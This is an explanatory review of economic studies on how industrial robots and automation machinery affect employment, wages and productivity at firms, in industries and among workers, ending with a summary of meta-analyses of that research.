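Regional figures combine firms that buy robots with firms that don't. Company records let economists separate the two. In most countries with such records, manufacturers that adopt robots go on to employ more people than similar firms without them. Economists disagree about whether the robots cause this growth and whether competitors lose more jobs than the adopters gain. The dispute is sharpest in France, where three teams studied manufacturers over overlapping periods and reached different conclusions.

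### Adopters sell more and employ more people

Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2021) followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016 in *Robots and Firms*. According to the working-paper version, output at firms that adopted robots rose by 20 to 25 percent within four years compared with similar firms, and labor's share of their costs fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. Employment rose by about 10 percent, while the average wage did not change.

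*Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics* (Humlum, 2021) found that Danish firms that adopt robots produce more, lay off production workers and hire technical staff such as engineers. Heckman (2023), in lecture slides on this research, reports that sales rise by 20 percent around the time of adoption and the total wage bill by 8 percent. Restrepo adds that the share of wages going to production jobs such as welding and assembly falls by 20 percent within five years. These figures imply that adopters' total pay to production workers falls by roughly 14 percent, even though the firms grow.

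The Canadian results differ for some groups of workers. *The Employment Consequences of Robots* (Dixon, Hong and Wu, 2020) used import records to identify firms that bought robots. These firms employed more low-skilled and high-skilled workers, but fewer managers and fewer people in jobs that require vocational training, such as machinists and technicians. Statistics Canada's *The Effect of Robots on Firm Performance and Employment* (2020) shows that the number of managers at firms that adopted robots fell by almost half between 2001 and 2006, compared with 5 percent at other firms. Dixon suggests that robots make fewer mistakes, so firms need fewer people to supervise the work. In surveys, firms that invested in robots gave more weight to product quality but not to cutting labor costs.

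In *Robots and Workers*, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) compared 218 Dutch firms that adopted robots with more than 46,000 other Dutch firms between 2009 and 2020. Adopters' output grew by 15 percent and their hours worked by 4 percent relative to similar firms. A firm counts as an adopter once it has imported robots worth about €2,500, far less than the price of a typical industrial robot, but higher thresholds gave similar results.

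| Country | Sales or output | Employment | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | +20 to 25% | +10% | −5 to −7 points |
| Denmark | +20% | +10% | −10 percent |
| Canada | – | almost +20%, before adjustments | – |
| Netherlands | +15% | +4% (hours) | −4.6 points |

The Canadian figure comes from Statistics Canada's summary. Its yearly data show a rise of about 15 percent from the year before adoption to the years after. After adjusting for other differences between firms, Dixon estimated that 1 percent more robot capital goes with 0.015 percent more employment, so a firm that doubles its stock of robots would employ about 1 percent more people.

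At firms that adopted robots in Spain, Denmark and the Netherlands, employment grew more slowly than sales and the labor share fell. The task model predicts this pattern when a firm automates and its customers buy much more when prices fall.

### Growing firms buy robots

Firms that adopt robots differ from other firms before they adopt them. Koch and colleagues found that larger, more productive Spanish firms were more likely to buy robots. Restrepo writes that American adopters were also growing faster than their competitors beforehand, and that firms may wait for a period of high demand before they invest.

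Suppose a parts maker wins a contract to supply a new car model. It would hire 150 people without robots, but it buys robots and hires 100. A rival without the contract hires nobody, so someone comparing the two firms would credit the robots with 100 new jobs, although they reduced hiring by 50.

To deal with this, economists compare adopters with firms of similar size, productivity and industry, and check whether the two groups were growing at the same rate before adoption. In Canada, they were growing at the same rate. Adopters' employment was flat for five years, then jumped by about a tenth in the year the robots arrived. But this check would not detect the car contract in the example, because the contract leads the parts maker to buy robots and hire people in the same year.

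Dixon also used an instrument that combines each industry's share of manual work in 1995 with the falling price of robots. It gave the same estimate of 0.015 percent. But the instrument relies partly on comparing industries, and those with a lot of manual work may have grown faster or slower for reasons unrelated to robots.

### Adopters and their competitors in France

In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) studied 55,390 French manufacturers that were active from 2010 to 2015. They combined customs records, tax files, a government survey and suppliers' client lists to find the firms that bought robots. Only 598 did, about 1 percent, but they employed 20 percent of all manufacturing workers. More than half of the firms with over 5,000 workers bought robots, compared with one in a thousand of those with ten or fewer.

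Over the five years, adopters' value added rose by 20 percent and their hours worked by 11 percent relative to similar firms. Their labor share fell by 4.3 percentage points, and production workers' share of their employment fell by 1.6 points. These averages give a firm with 15 employees the same weight as one with 5,000. When the economists gave larger firms more weight, the estimated increases were 9 percent for value added and 5 percent for hours, and the gains in productivity and hourly wages disappeared.

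They then measured how much each firm competed with adopters, based on the products it sold. Two firms in the same main industry can differ on this measure if one also sells products in a field where robots are common. When adopters' share of a firm's markets was 10 percentage points higher, the firm's employment fell by 2.5 percent, a sign of business stealing.

Other countries show similar losses. VoxEU's *Robots and firms* reports that Spanish firms without robots lost 10 percent of their jobs when robot users' share of industry sales rose from zero to half. That is about 2 percent for every 10-point rise in that share, close to the French figure. Dutch firms whose competitors adopted robots also cut hours.

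Acemoglu and colleagues estimated the effect on French manufacturing as a whole by adding up the gains and losses. After accounting for competitors' robots, they found that adopters' employment rose by 3.5 percent. Adopters had a fifth of all workers, so this raised total employment by 0.7 percent. For the average worker's firm, competitors that adopted robots held about 16 percent of the market, which lowered total employment by 3.9 percent. The net effect was a 3.2 percent fall in total employment. Many summaries describe this as the effect of a 20-point increase in robot adoption, meaning that firms with 20 percent of all workers adopt robots, not that the number of robots rises by 20 percent.

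The 3.2 percent loss depends heavily on how it is calculated. With a different assumption about how much firms sell per worker, the loss is 4.1 percent. When the economists compared firms within broader industries, it was about 1.2 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues have a good reason to give large firms more weight, since these firms matter more for total employment, but the same calculation would show a gain of about 0.5 percent using their estimates that count every firm equally.

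They also compared whole industries. Industries with 20 points more robot adoption had between 1.4 and 2.9 percent less employment growth, but every estimate was less than twice its standard error.

The study also did not use an instrumental variable to establish that robots caused the changes. A firm with a popular new product may take customers from its rivals and buy robots to keep up with orders. The rivals would then lose jobs because of the product, but the calculation would count those losses as an effect of robots. In the abstract of the published version, Acemoglu and colleagues call the overall result a "negative association". Adopters that exported did tend to lower their export prices, which supports the paper's explanation, although this estimate is imprecise.

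The findings on the labor share are firmer. In French manufacturing as a whole, the labor share fell by 0.93 percentage points between 2010 and 2015, even though it rose at the average firm. This was mainly because adopters were much larger than other firms, so the drop in their labor share outweighed small increases at thousands of others.

### A wider class of machines

*Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2020) reached a more favorable conclusion. It studied how French manufacturers from 1995 to 2017 responded when machinery in general became cheaper. Its broadest measure is the value of all industrial equipment and tools on a firm's balance sheet. A narrower one covers imports of machines that automate production, including robots, computer-controlled machine tools, automatic conveyors and textile machines.

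After firms or plants invested in such machinery, their employment rose, including among unskilled industrial workers. Their growth before the investment did not differ from that of other firms. But a sudden increase in demand could still have caused both the investment and the hiring, so Aghion and colleagues looked for a reason to invest that was unrelated to the firm's own sales.

The economists used changes in the quality and price of foreign machines. Suppose one French firm has long bought its machines from a German supplier and another from an Italian one. If the German supplier improves its machines or lowers its prices, the first firm has more reason to invest. The economists could not observe these changes, so they inferred them from the supplier countries' gains in market share in Switzerland and EU countries other than France. This is another shift-share design, with a firm's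 existing suppliers in place of a region's industries.

A 10 percent increase in automation machinery raised a firm's employment by 3.7 percent and its sales by about the same amount. Employment at competing firms fell, as Acemoglu and colleagues also found. Yet when the economists repeated the analysis for whole industries, a 10 percent increase in machinery raised employment by 9.3 percent.

The larger industry figure is surprising because it includes the competitors' losses. New firms account for part of the difference. Among firms that existed throughout, industry employment rose by 5.9 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues leave out new firms because their calculation covers only manufacturers active from 2010 to 2015.

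The industry-level employment gains occurred only where French producers faced a lot of competition from imports. In industries with less import competition than the median, investment had no significant effect on total employment, although the firms that invested still grew. Aghion and colleagues conclude that French firms took much of their new business from foreign producers in the industries more exposed to imports, and from each other in the rest.

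### Robot imports and job losses

*Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes* (Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues, 2023) used French data from 1994 to 2013 but counted only imported robots. Its sample has 57,110 manufacturers with more than ten employees, 859 of which imported robots. It excludes the two largest French carmakers because their accounts are not comparable over time.

Bonfiglioli and colleagues also found that after a firm first imported robots, its employment was about 11 percent higher than before, relative to other firms in its industry. They concluded that rising demand had led firms both to hire people and to buy robots. Over the four years leading up to the year before adoption, these firms had already grown about 9 percent more than others, and after adoption their lead in employment gradually disappeared.

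To isolate the effect of robots, they calculated each firm's exposure to automation by multiplying two numbers. The first is the share of the firm's workers in 1994 whose jobs robots could do, such as welding or assembly. The second is the ratio of imported robots to all capital at other firms in its industry at the start of the period. A firm with many assemblers is therefore highly exposed if it makes car parts, but not if it makes wine, because winemakers use few robots.

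More exposed firms were more likely to import robots later, and their employment grew more slowly. Annual employment growth at firms with many replaceable workers, relative to firms with few, was about 0.36 percentage points lower in an industry well suited to robots than in one poorly suited to them. Value added per worker increased, but sales did not clearly change. The economists roughly estimate that robots reduced employment at adopters by 2.8 percent a year relative to other firms. Over ten years, that would add up to a loss of about a quarter of the jobs at these firms, whereas the simple comparison shows a gain of 11 percent.

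The negative estimate has weaknesses of its own. It is only slightly more than twice its standard error, and it disappears when the economists measure each industry's suitability with IFR data on American robots, which cover only 13 broad industries. The estimated effect is also just as large among firms that never imported a robot. Bonfiglioli and colleagues point out that such firms may have bought robots from French suppliers. But if many of them had no robots, something else must have reduced their employment, such as another technology that replaces the same workers. The result is therefore better evidence that firms with replaceable workers lost jobs than it is of how many jobs each adopter lost.

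### Why the French results differ

The table compares the three studies.

| | Acemoglu and colleagues | Aghion and colleagues | Bonfiglioli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2010–2015 | 1995–2017 | 1994–2013 |
| Machines | Robots | Industrial equipment, including imported automation machinery | Imported robots |
| Comparison | Adopters and similar firms | Firms whose foreign suppliers improved, and others | Firms more and less exposed to robots |
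| Employment at firms that automate | +5% to +11% | +3.7% for 10% more machinery | −2.8% a year |
| Employment in the industry | −3.2% | +9.3% for 10% more machinery | Not estimated |

The results differ partly because the studies count different things as automation. Robots make up less than 0.3 percent of total spending on equipment, according to an estimate that Aghion and colleagues cite. Their results therefore mostly reflect other machines, many of which need an operator or help workers do their jobs. Bonfiglioli and colleagues tested whether this matters by adding other machines for lifting, handling and welding to their measure of robots. The estimated job loss fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that other machinery does less harm to employment than robots do, but the broader measure still did not show the gains that Aghion and colleagues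 found.

Regional studies of France also suggest that the type of machine matters. Aghion, Antonin and Bunel (2019) concluded that robots reduced employment in French regions, as Acemoglu and colleagues note. But Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023), in *The local labor market effects of modern manufacturing capital*, found that employment and wages rose in commuting zones with more investment in manufacturing equipment. The later study does not establish whether the equipment caused these gains, because it compares areas before and after they invested, and firms tend to invest where business is already good.

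The studies also estimate effects on different firms. An instrument can show the effect of machines only on firms that change their investment in response to it. Aghion and colleagues' instrument affects firms that already import machinery, since a better German supplier matters most to its existing customers. Bonfiglioli and colleagues focus on firms with many workers whom a robot could replace. The first group may be expanding production with familiar equipment, while the second may be replacing people for the first time. Both estimates could therefore be correct for the firms they cover.

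Finally, the answer depends on whose job losses a study counts. Bonfiglioli and colleagues compare firms within an industry and do not estimate the effect on the industry as a whole. Acemoglu and colleagues include French competitors, and Aghion and colleagues do too in their industry estimates, but neither team counts jobs lost abroad.

Suppose a French furniture maker automates, cuts its prices and wins orders that its rivals would have needed 100 people to fill. It needs only 80. If it took the orders from French rivals, the French industry loses 20 jobs. If it took them from Italian rivals, the French industry gains 80 jobs, but the two countries together still lose 20. The French gain may be what matters to a French government, but it would shrink if Italian firms bought the same machines and won the orders back.

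Aghion and colleagues suggest that trade could also explain why robots did more harm in the United States, where firms sell more of their output at home and compete more with each other. Their results support only part of this argument, because they found no clear change in employment in sheltered French industries, whereas American regions lost jobs.

### Does machinery investment displace workers?

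Restrepo, who co-wrote *Competing with Robots*, thinks that much of the investment Aghion and colleagues studied was at the intensive margin, as when a firm replaces an automatic conveyor with a faster one, and so displaced no workers. He argues that the instrument mainly captures such purchases because it works through existing suppliers. That is plausible, but a firm can also buy a machine from an existing supplier to automate another task.

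Aghion and colleagues accept that their data include both machines that replace workers and machines that replace older machines. They wanted to know the effect of typical machinery, because a tax or subsidy usually applies to both. In their view, the investment automated some work, but firms sold so much more that they needed additional workers.

One way to test these explanations is to look at the labor share, which in the task model falls when a firm automates tasks but normally not when it only improves its existing machines. Accounts of the French results conflict, however. In their 2022 draft, Aghion and colleagues report that the labor share fell and that firms both created and eliminated more jobs, which they see as signs of automation. But in a footnote they call the labor share stable, and Restrepo reads their main results as showing no change in it.

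Studies of government programs provide clearer evidence, because firms invested in response to a policy and not just because demand was rising. In Finland, Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri studied subsidies for advanced manufacturing equipment. Restrepo reports that firms increased sales and employment, but their labor share and mix of workers did not change. In the United States, Curtis and co-authors studied a tax break that let firms deduct the cost of new equipment sooner. Between 2001 and 2011, firms that benefited more from it invested more and hired more people, including production workers. Wages did not increase, and the labor share did not fall.

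Aghion and colleagues see the American study as support for their findings. Curtis and co-authors also estimated competing firms' losses with a model and found that total demand for labor still rose. The evidence from both programs therefore supports the view that ordinary investment in machinery creates jobs at the firms that invest. But if these firms had automated many tasks and grown enough to make up for it, their labor share should still have fallen. It didn't, which fits Restrepo's explanation better. Finnish firms mostly used the subsidies to buy machinery for new products, and the American tax break applied to equipment in general.

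Local governments in China ran a narrower program that subsidized robots and computer-controlled machine tools. Cheng and co-authors used differences between cities to estimate its effects from 2015 to 2018. According to Restrepo, a 10 percent subsidy reduced firms' labor share by 2 to 3.5 percentage points. The contrast with Finland and the United States suggests that the kind of machine matters, and that studies of equipment in general are a poor guide to the effects of robots.

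## What happened to individual workers and skill groups

A firm or a region can keep the same number of jobs while some of its workers lose theirs. Suppose a plant installs robots and 50 assemblers leave. The plant hires 30 technicians, and a software company nearby hires 20 graduates. Total employment in the town has not changed, so a regional study would find no effect, yet some of the assemblers may be out of work for years. To measure such losses, economists have to follow individual workers, using tax records, social security files and old censuses that show the same person before and after the machines arrived.

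### Workers at Dutch firms that automate

*What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) used data on 35,567 Dutch firms from 2000 to 2016, covering all private industries except finance. These firms report how much they pay outside specialists for automation, such as self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. This spending averages only 0.44 percent of a firm's costs, but it comes in bursts. The economists counted a year as an automation event if the firm spent at least three times its usual share of costs on automation. About 29 percent of the firms had at least one such event.

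Firms with an automation event grew about 2 percentage points a year faster than firms without one, so the two groups are hard to compare. Bessen and colleagues instead compared workers at firms that had just automated with workers at firms that would automate five or more years later. They matched workers by industry and earlier earnings, and looked mainly at those with at least three years at their firm.

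These workers lost 1 percent of a year's pay in the year of the event, and the annual loss grew to 3 percent four years later. In total, they lost 10 percent of one year's pay, or about €4,000. The published article of the same title (Bessen, Goos and colleagues 2025) estimates the total loss at 9 percent. An early draft, *Automatic Reaction*, estimated it at 8 percent.

More workers left automating firms, but they left gradually. In the fifth year, 12.5 percent of the workers still at automating firms left, compared with 8.8 percent in the comparison group. Over the five years, workers at automating firms spent about 13 more days without a job. Bessen and colleagues attribute the lost income to this time out of work, since the daily pay of people who had jobs did not clearly fall. But 13 days is at most 5 percent of a year's working days, so it explains at most half of a 10 percent loss.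 The rest could come from a fall in daily pay too small to measure reliably.

Individual losses also differed widely from the average, because most people stayed at their firms. If the whole loss fell on one worker in ten, each would lose a full year's pay. Unemployment insurance and other benefits replaced only about 15 percent of the lost earnings.

By contrast, workers lost no income when their firms sharply increased spending on computers. This fits the task model's distinction between machines that take over tasks and tools that people use to do them, although the computer figures cover only hardware.

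Bessen and colleagues could not check whether assemblers lost while engineers gained, because the records don't show occupations. In *Robots and Workers*, Acemoglu and colleagues could compare workers by type of job at Dutch firms that imported robots. After a firm adopted robots, the hourly wages of its blue-collar workers in routine jobs fell by about 5 percent, and those of its other workers rose by about 3.5 percent.

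Much of this difference came from who worked at these firms. Before buying robots, they already employed people with unusually high earning potential in the jobs that robots don't do. When the economists compared each person's wage with their own earlier wage, the gain for other workers shrank to 1.5 percent. The loss for routine workers shrank to 0.8 percent, which could be due to chance. Routine workers still fell 2.3 percent behind their colleagues, and that gap is less likely to be due to chance. The estimates mostly reflect the first years after adoption, so they may miss losses that build up slowly.

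The two Dutch studies differ on what kind of losses workers suffered. Bessen and colleagues found more time out of work but no clear change in daily pay, while Acemoglu and colleagues found a wage gap but no clear change in whether existing workers kept a job. Firm size may explain part of the difference. Robot importers are mostly large, and Bessen and colleagues found bigger losses at small firms, which have fewer other jobs to offer.

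### Telephone operators and the women who came after them

In 1920, connecting telephone calls by plugging wires into a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Over the next two decades AT&T, which ran most of the network, introduced dial telephones that let callers make the connection themselves. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied how this affected the operators and the women who entered the labor market later.

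Cities switched to dial telephone service at different times, sometimes for reasons unrelated to their economies. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, kept its operators until 1939. After a switch, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent almost at once, a faster decline than in any job covered by the robot studies.

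Many women had married and taken their husband's surname, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to find the same women in the census ten years later. They compared operators in cities that had switched with operators elsewhere, and compared both groups with similar working women from the same neighborhoods. The table gives the effect of the switch ten years later, in percentage points.

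| Age before the switch | Still a telephone operator | Working in any job |
|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | −5.0 | −2.8, not significant |
| 21–25 | −8.3 | −3.2, not significant |
| 26 and over | −12.0 | −7.5 |
| All ages | −8.1 | −3.6 |

The figures look small for a job that nearly vanished because most operators would have left it within ten years anyway, often to marry. In cities without dial service, operators were only about 24 points more likely than similar women to be operators a decade later, and the switch removed a third of that. (Restrepo's review of the field gives 8 points as the fall in employment, but that figure refers to work as an operator.)

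Former telephone operators who still worked were in occupations that paid about 5 percent less than the ones they would otherwise have had. A government survey from the time found a similar pattern among 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 51 had jobs, including 18 with the telephone company, but many had been unemployed in between and earned less than before.

Younger women who had not yet started work did much better. Operator jobs had made up about 2 percent of employment among young, white, American-born women, and because turnover was high, 10 or 15 percent of some age groups might have started out in one. Yet the employment rate of later generations did not fall. More of them became typists and secretaries, and others took lower-paid work in restaurants. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages fell in these cities, though wage data from the period are limited.

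Dial telephones barely raised productivity, so Feigenbaum and Gross think these jobs came from new tasks rather than the productivity effect. Most of the additional secretaries worked in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests firms found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire.

### Lost income and blocked careers in the United States

Other economists have followed American workers whose occupations were exposed to automation in general. Cortes (2016) used a long-running household survey to study people who held routine jobs in 1980. According to Restrepo, their income fell by 17 percent relative to other workers' over the next 20 years. This loss is much larger than in the Dutch studies, but Cortes covers a longer period and does not measure automation directly. The figure also includes any harm from import competition and offshoring, which affected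 routine jobs too.

According to Bessen and colleagues, Cortes found that people who left routine occupations had faster wage growth than those who stayed. But the telephone operators who changed occupation ended up in lower-paid ones. A likely reason for the difference is that many of the workers Cortes studied left for a better offer, while the operators had no choice.

Kogan, Papanikolaou and co-authors measured exposure by comparing the text of important patents with descriptions of what each occupation does. A patent that describes something workers in an occupation do probably threatens their tasks. Restrepo reports that, in Social Security records, they found workers' income was 2.3 percent lower ten years after exposure to labor-replacing technology rose by one standard deviation. In *Technology, Vintage-Specific Human Capital, and Labor Displacement* (2021), they found losses at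 both ends of the pay scale. They think machines took over the tasks of low-paid workers, while some skills of the highest-paid workers became obsolete.

A later version, *Technology and Labor Displacement* (2023), separates technologies that replace labor from those that make it more useful. Technologies of the second kind raised total pay in the affected occupations, mostly because employers hired more people. New entrants earned more, but people already in the occupation earned less, especially if they were older, well paid and in white-collar jobs. An experienced draftsman, for example, may lose an advantage over beginners when design software arrives, even if the firm needs more designers.

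Robots can also reduce a worker's chances of moving up. In *Robotization and occupational mobility*, a Brookings article, Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026) calculated the "career value" of American occupations, which is the discounted lifetime income a worker can expect, given the chance of moving to other occupations and what those pay. A factory job that often leads to a supervisor's post can have a higher career value than one that pays slightly more but offers no promotion. The economists combined career moves from 18 million résumés with official wage data.

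Petrova and colleagues found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered local career values by about 1.5 percent, or $3,360. Two-thirds of the drop came from lower wages and one-third from fewer moves into better-paid occupations. The wage part, about 1 percent, is close to the 0.77 percent fall in local wages that Acemoglu and Restrepo found, but the two studies used much the same method, so the similar result is not independent confirmation. Career value is a forecast based on other people's moves, and people who post résumés on job boards may differ from those who stay in their jobs.

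Workers with 6 to 20 years of experience lost the most, and Petrova and colleagues link this to skills that fit one career path. Men's chances of advancement fell more than women's, although women in exposed areas were more likely to be demoted from management.

### Comparing 500 groups of workers

A study that follows displaced workers misses the harm to other people who compete with them for new jobs. Economists include that harm by comparing whole groups of workers across the country.

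In a 2022 study, Acemoglu and Restrepo divided Americans into 500 groups by sex, age, education, race and birthplace. One group, for example, was native-born white men aged 26 to 35 without a high school diploma. They estimated what share of each group's tasks automation took over between 1980 and 2016. Their measure covers robots, other specialized machinery and software, so the results don't show the effect of robots alone.

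According to Restrepo, if a group of workers lost 10 percent more of its tasks than another, its wages fell by 15 percent relative to the other group's and its employment rate by 4.4 percentage points. Differences in task displacement account for about half the differences in wage growth between groups. The result held when the economists adjusted for education and for how well each group's industries did.

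The 15 percent is a relative effect, because a comparison between groups, like one between regions, has a missing intercept. Real wages in the more displaced group may have fallen by 15 percent while the other group's did not change, or risen by 5 percent while the other group's rose by 20 percent.

Acemoglu and Restrepo used their model, as they did for robots, to estimate that automation raised average wages by about 6 percent after 1980. By that estimate, a group whose wages fell 15 percent behind the average would have lost roughly 9 percent in real terms, while a group that kept pace would have gained 6 percent. "Half of the change in the wage structure" therefore refers to how unequally wages grew across groups, and does not mean that automation cut wages by half.

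The main weakness is that nobody observed the tasks that machines took over. Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred them from industries where automation had lowered the labor share, and assumed that the losses fell on people in routine jobs there. If something else hurt the same workers in those industries, the measure could wrongly count the harm as an effect of automation. Restrepo reports that changes in union membership and in firms' pricing power do not explain the link between automation and the labor share. He also accepts that most research on automation relies on indirect measures, and that economists still do not know what share of tasks machines have taken over in the past decade.

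Feigenbaum and Gross add that such a study can hardly isolate a single shock or separate existing workers from future ones. Almost no one aged 26 to 35 in 2016 was alive in 1980, so a fall in that age group's relative wages could mean that experienced workers lost good jobs or that later generations never got them.

### Tenure, job protection and nearby jobs

Long service was often a disadvantage. Bessen and colleagues found no loss of income among people who had been at an automating firm for less than three years. These workers may have adapted more easily because fewer of their skills were specific to the firm, or the firm may have hired them with the new technology in mind. Longer-serving workers lost income even though nearly all had permanent contracts, which Dutch law makes costly to end. Such contracts probably explain why people left gradually instead of in one mass layoff.

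Protecting existing workers can also shift the harm from robots to people looking for work. German manufacturing plants kept many of their existing workers, but young people found fewer openings there. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that strict Dutch dismissal rules hid some of robots' effect on employment and may also have discouraged hiring.

Older workers can retire early, which spares them unemployment but passes part of the cost to the pension system. In the Dutch data, automation raised the share of long-serving workers in early retirement by 0.3 percentage points after five years, from a base of 1.7 percent. Bertermann, Dauth and colleagues found in *Training or Retiring?* that robots also increased early retirement among German factory workers between 1994 and 2014. These workers mostly went straight from their jobs into retirement. Workers who retired early because of imports more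 often drew unemployment benefits until their pensions began.

Retraining did little to help the workers whom robots affected most directly. Bertermann and colleagues found that more people took part in training in German areas with more robots, but the increase was in local services, not manufacturing. This matches the growth of service jobs in those areas.

Workers with less education were more vulnerable, but a degree did not fully protect against losses. At Dutch firms that adopted robots, wages fell for people with at most a basic secondary education and rose for everyone else. In the published version of their study, Bessen and colleagues found larger losses among people with mid-level education, perhaps because their data include office and service automation. Petrova and colleagues found that robots lowered career values by similar amounts for Americans with and without a college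 education. Graduates whose own tasks are safe can still lose when local employers cut back and there are fewer chances to move to a better job.

The other jobs available nearby also mattered for entrants. Young women who could no longer become telephone operators did well in most cities because offices and restaurants were hiring. Feigenbaum and Gross found that the loss of operator jobs outweighed the growth of other work during the Great Depression and in cities that depended on manufacturing, which offered young women less work.

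## Pooling the studies: what the meta-analyses find

Dozens of studies disagree about the effects of robots, so a reader can find one to support almost any view. A meta-analysis collects the estimates from a whole field, calculates their average, and tests why they differ. Economists have done this for the effects of robots on employment, wages and productivity, and all the averages are close to zero. How much we can conclude about jobs from these averages depends on which estimates economists included and how they calculated the averages.

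### How economists combine the estimates

Studies of robots report their results in different units, such as percentage points of the employment ratio or the percentage change in a firm's hours. To combine them, economists convert each estimate to a partial correlation, a number between −1 and 1. It expresses how closely robots and the outcome move together after adjusting for the study's other variables:

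*partial correlation = t ÷ √(t² + degrees of freedom)*

Here *t* is the estimate divided by its standard error, and the degrees of freedom are roughly the number of observations. By a common rule of thumb in economics, a partial correlation of 0.07 is small, 0.17 is moderate and 0.33 is large. Most meta-analyses give more weight to precise estimates, which have small standard errors.

The average will be wrong if some results go unpublished because researchers or journals favor those that are statistically significant or fit their expectations. This is called publication bias. Suppose robots have no effect on productivity. A study with a standard error of 0.01 will usually produce an estimate between −0.02 and 0.02. One with a standard error of 0.10 can easily produce anything between −0.20 and 0.20, and its estimate must be about 0.20 to be significant. If journals print only significant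 gains, the published imprecise studies will report large gains, while the precise ones will stay near zero. Without this selection, imprecise estimates would scatter evenly on both sides of the average.

Economists test for this asymmetry by fitting a line that relates the estimates to their standard errors. The line's slope measures the bias, and its value at a standard error of zero is the average effect corrected for that bias.

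### Averages near zero

Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2025), in *Robots vs. Workers*, pooled 644 estimates of robots' effect on employment from 33 studies, and 195 estimates of their effect on wages from 19 of those studies. The working-paper version, *Will robot replace workers?* (2024), reports averages of −0.02 for employment and −0.03 for wages before correcting for publication bias. The economists found little sign of this bias in the employment estimates, and their corrected averages for employment lie between about −0.01 and 0.02.

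For wages, they concluded that researchers report too many negative results, but only three of their six tests clearly show this. The corrected averages range from −0.03 to 0.09, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

*Robots and Wages* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2025) collected a much larger set of 2,143 wage estimates from 53 papers and also found an average close to zero, with only limited evidence of a bias toward negative results. Two studies from the University of Canterbury in New Zealand reached similar conclusions. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Robotics upon Labour Employment* (Tier, 2022, a master's thesis) found no clear relationship between robots and employment and no publication bias. *Do Robots Decrease Humans' Wages?* (Logchies, Coupé and Reed, 2024) found no clear evidence of a sizeable effect on wages.

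Schneider (2025), in *Do robots boost productivity?*, pooled estimates of robots' effect on labor productivity, total factor productivity, and a version of total factor productivity that penalizes pollution. The simple average is 0.09, a small gain. It drops to 0.01 when more precise estimates get more weight, and to 0.01 or less under most corrections for publication bias.

| Meta-analysis | Outcome | Studies | Estimates | Average effect | Publication bias |
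|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarascio and colleagues | Employment | 33 | 644 | Near zero | Little or none |
| Guarascio and colleagues | Wages | 19 | 195 | Near zero, direction uncertain | Toward negative results |
| Tier | Employment | 32 | 2,438 | No clear effect | None found |
| Jurkat and colleagues | Wages | 53 | 2,143 | Near zero | Weak, toward negative results |
| Logchies and colleagues | Wages | 52 | 2,586 | No sizeable effect | – |
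| Schneider | Productivity | 85 | 1,849 | Very small gain | Strong, toward positive results |

The meta-analyses draw on many of the same studies, so their agreement on employment and wages is weaker evidence than their number suggests. For example, both meta-analyses of employment include *Robots and Jobs*.

The difference in publication bias may arise because most economists expect new machines to raise productivity, so a researcher who finds a drop may suspect a mistake and keep looking. Theory allows for both job gains and job losses, and Guarascio and colleagues suggest that researchers therefore report both.

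Asymmetry alone would be weak evidence of bias, because imprecise estimates often come from comparisons of a few industries or countries, where robots may really be more closely linked to productivity than they are in data on thousands of firms. But Schneider found a similar asymmetry among firm-level studies alone. Estimates also cluster just above the threshold for statistical significance. Of all the estimates, 57 percent are significantly positive and only 3 percent significantly negative. A statistical model of publication implies that a significantly positive estimate was almost 20 times as likely to appear as a significantly negative one.

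### What makes the estimates higher or lower

American studies report worse effects on employment than studies of other rich countries outside the EU. In the working paper by Guarascio and colleagues, the American partial correlations are 0.10 to 0.18 lower. Much of this gap could come from a single study, *Robots and Jobs*. Tier took 349 estimates from it, averaging −0.22, while the averages of four other American studies lie between −0.01 and −0.03.

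Guarascio and colleagues and Jurkat and colleagues both find that studies limited to manufacturing report worse effects on wages. This fits the German evidence that factories lost jobs while services gained them. Guarascio and colleagues also found that middle-skilled workers' wages suffered most, while the result for low-skilled workers was not robust. Employment effects were more favorable for people in non-routine jobs.

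Jurkat and colleagues found more negative wage effects in studies that adjust for trade. This may be because the American industries hit hardest by Chinese imports tended to add fewer robots. A study that ignores trade would then compare industries that added more robots with industries hurt by imports, which would make robots' effect on wages look more positive than it is.

Employment estimates are also more favorable in studies that don't try to separate the effect of robots from other causes of growth, as one would expect if growing firms buy robots. But for productivity, Schneider found no robust difference between studies that address this problem and those that don't.

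The meta-analyses contradict each other on studies that use country-level data. Jurkat and colleagues report more negative wage effects in these studies, and Guarascio and colleagues report much more positive ones. The second result deserves less trust. Guarascio and colleagues used wage estimates from only 19 studies to separate the influence of 17 variables, so one unusual study could determine the result for a whole category.

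### What an average near zero can hide

Guarascio and colleagues write that their results "challenge the alarmist narrative" of widespread technological unemployment. The pooled evidence counts against the idea that robots have caused large job losses wherever firms adopted them. But it does not contradict the best-known negative estimate, Acemoglu and Restrepo's national figure of about 400,000 lost jobs, because a loss of that size is far from mass unemployment.

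An average can also be zero when robots reduce employment. For example, one study of a country might find that employment at firms with robots grew by 4 percent relative to firms without them. A second might find that employment in industries with many robots fell by 3 percent relative to other industries, because firms that adopted robots took business from their rivals. A third might find that employment in regions exposed to robots fell by 1 percent relative to other regions. The average of the three is zero, but all of them are consistent with a fall in the country's total employment. Meta-analyses can test whether results differ by level of analysis, but an average across levels does not estimate the effect on firms, industries or regions.

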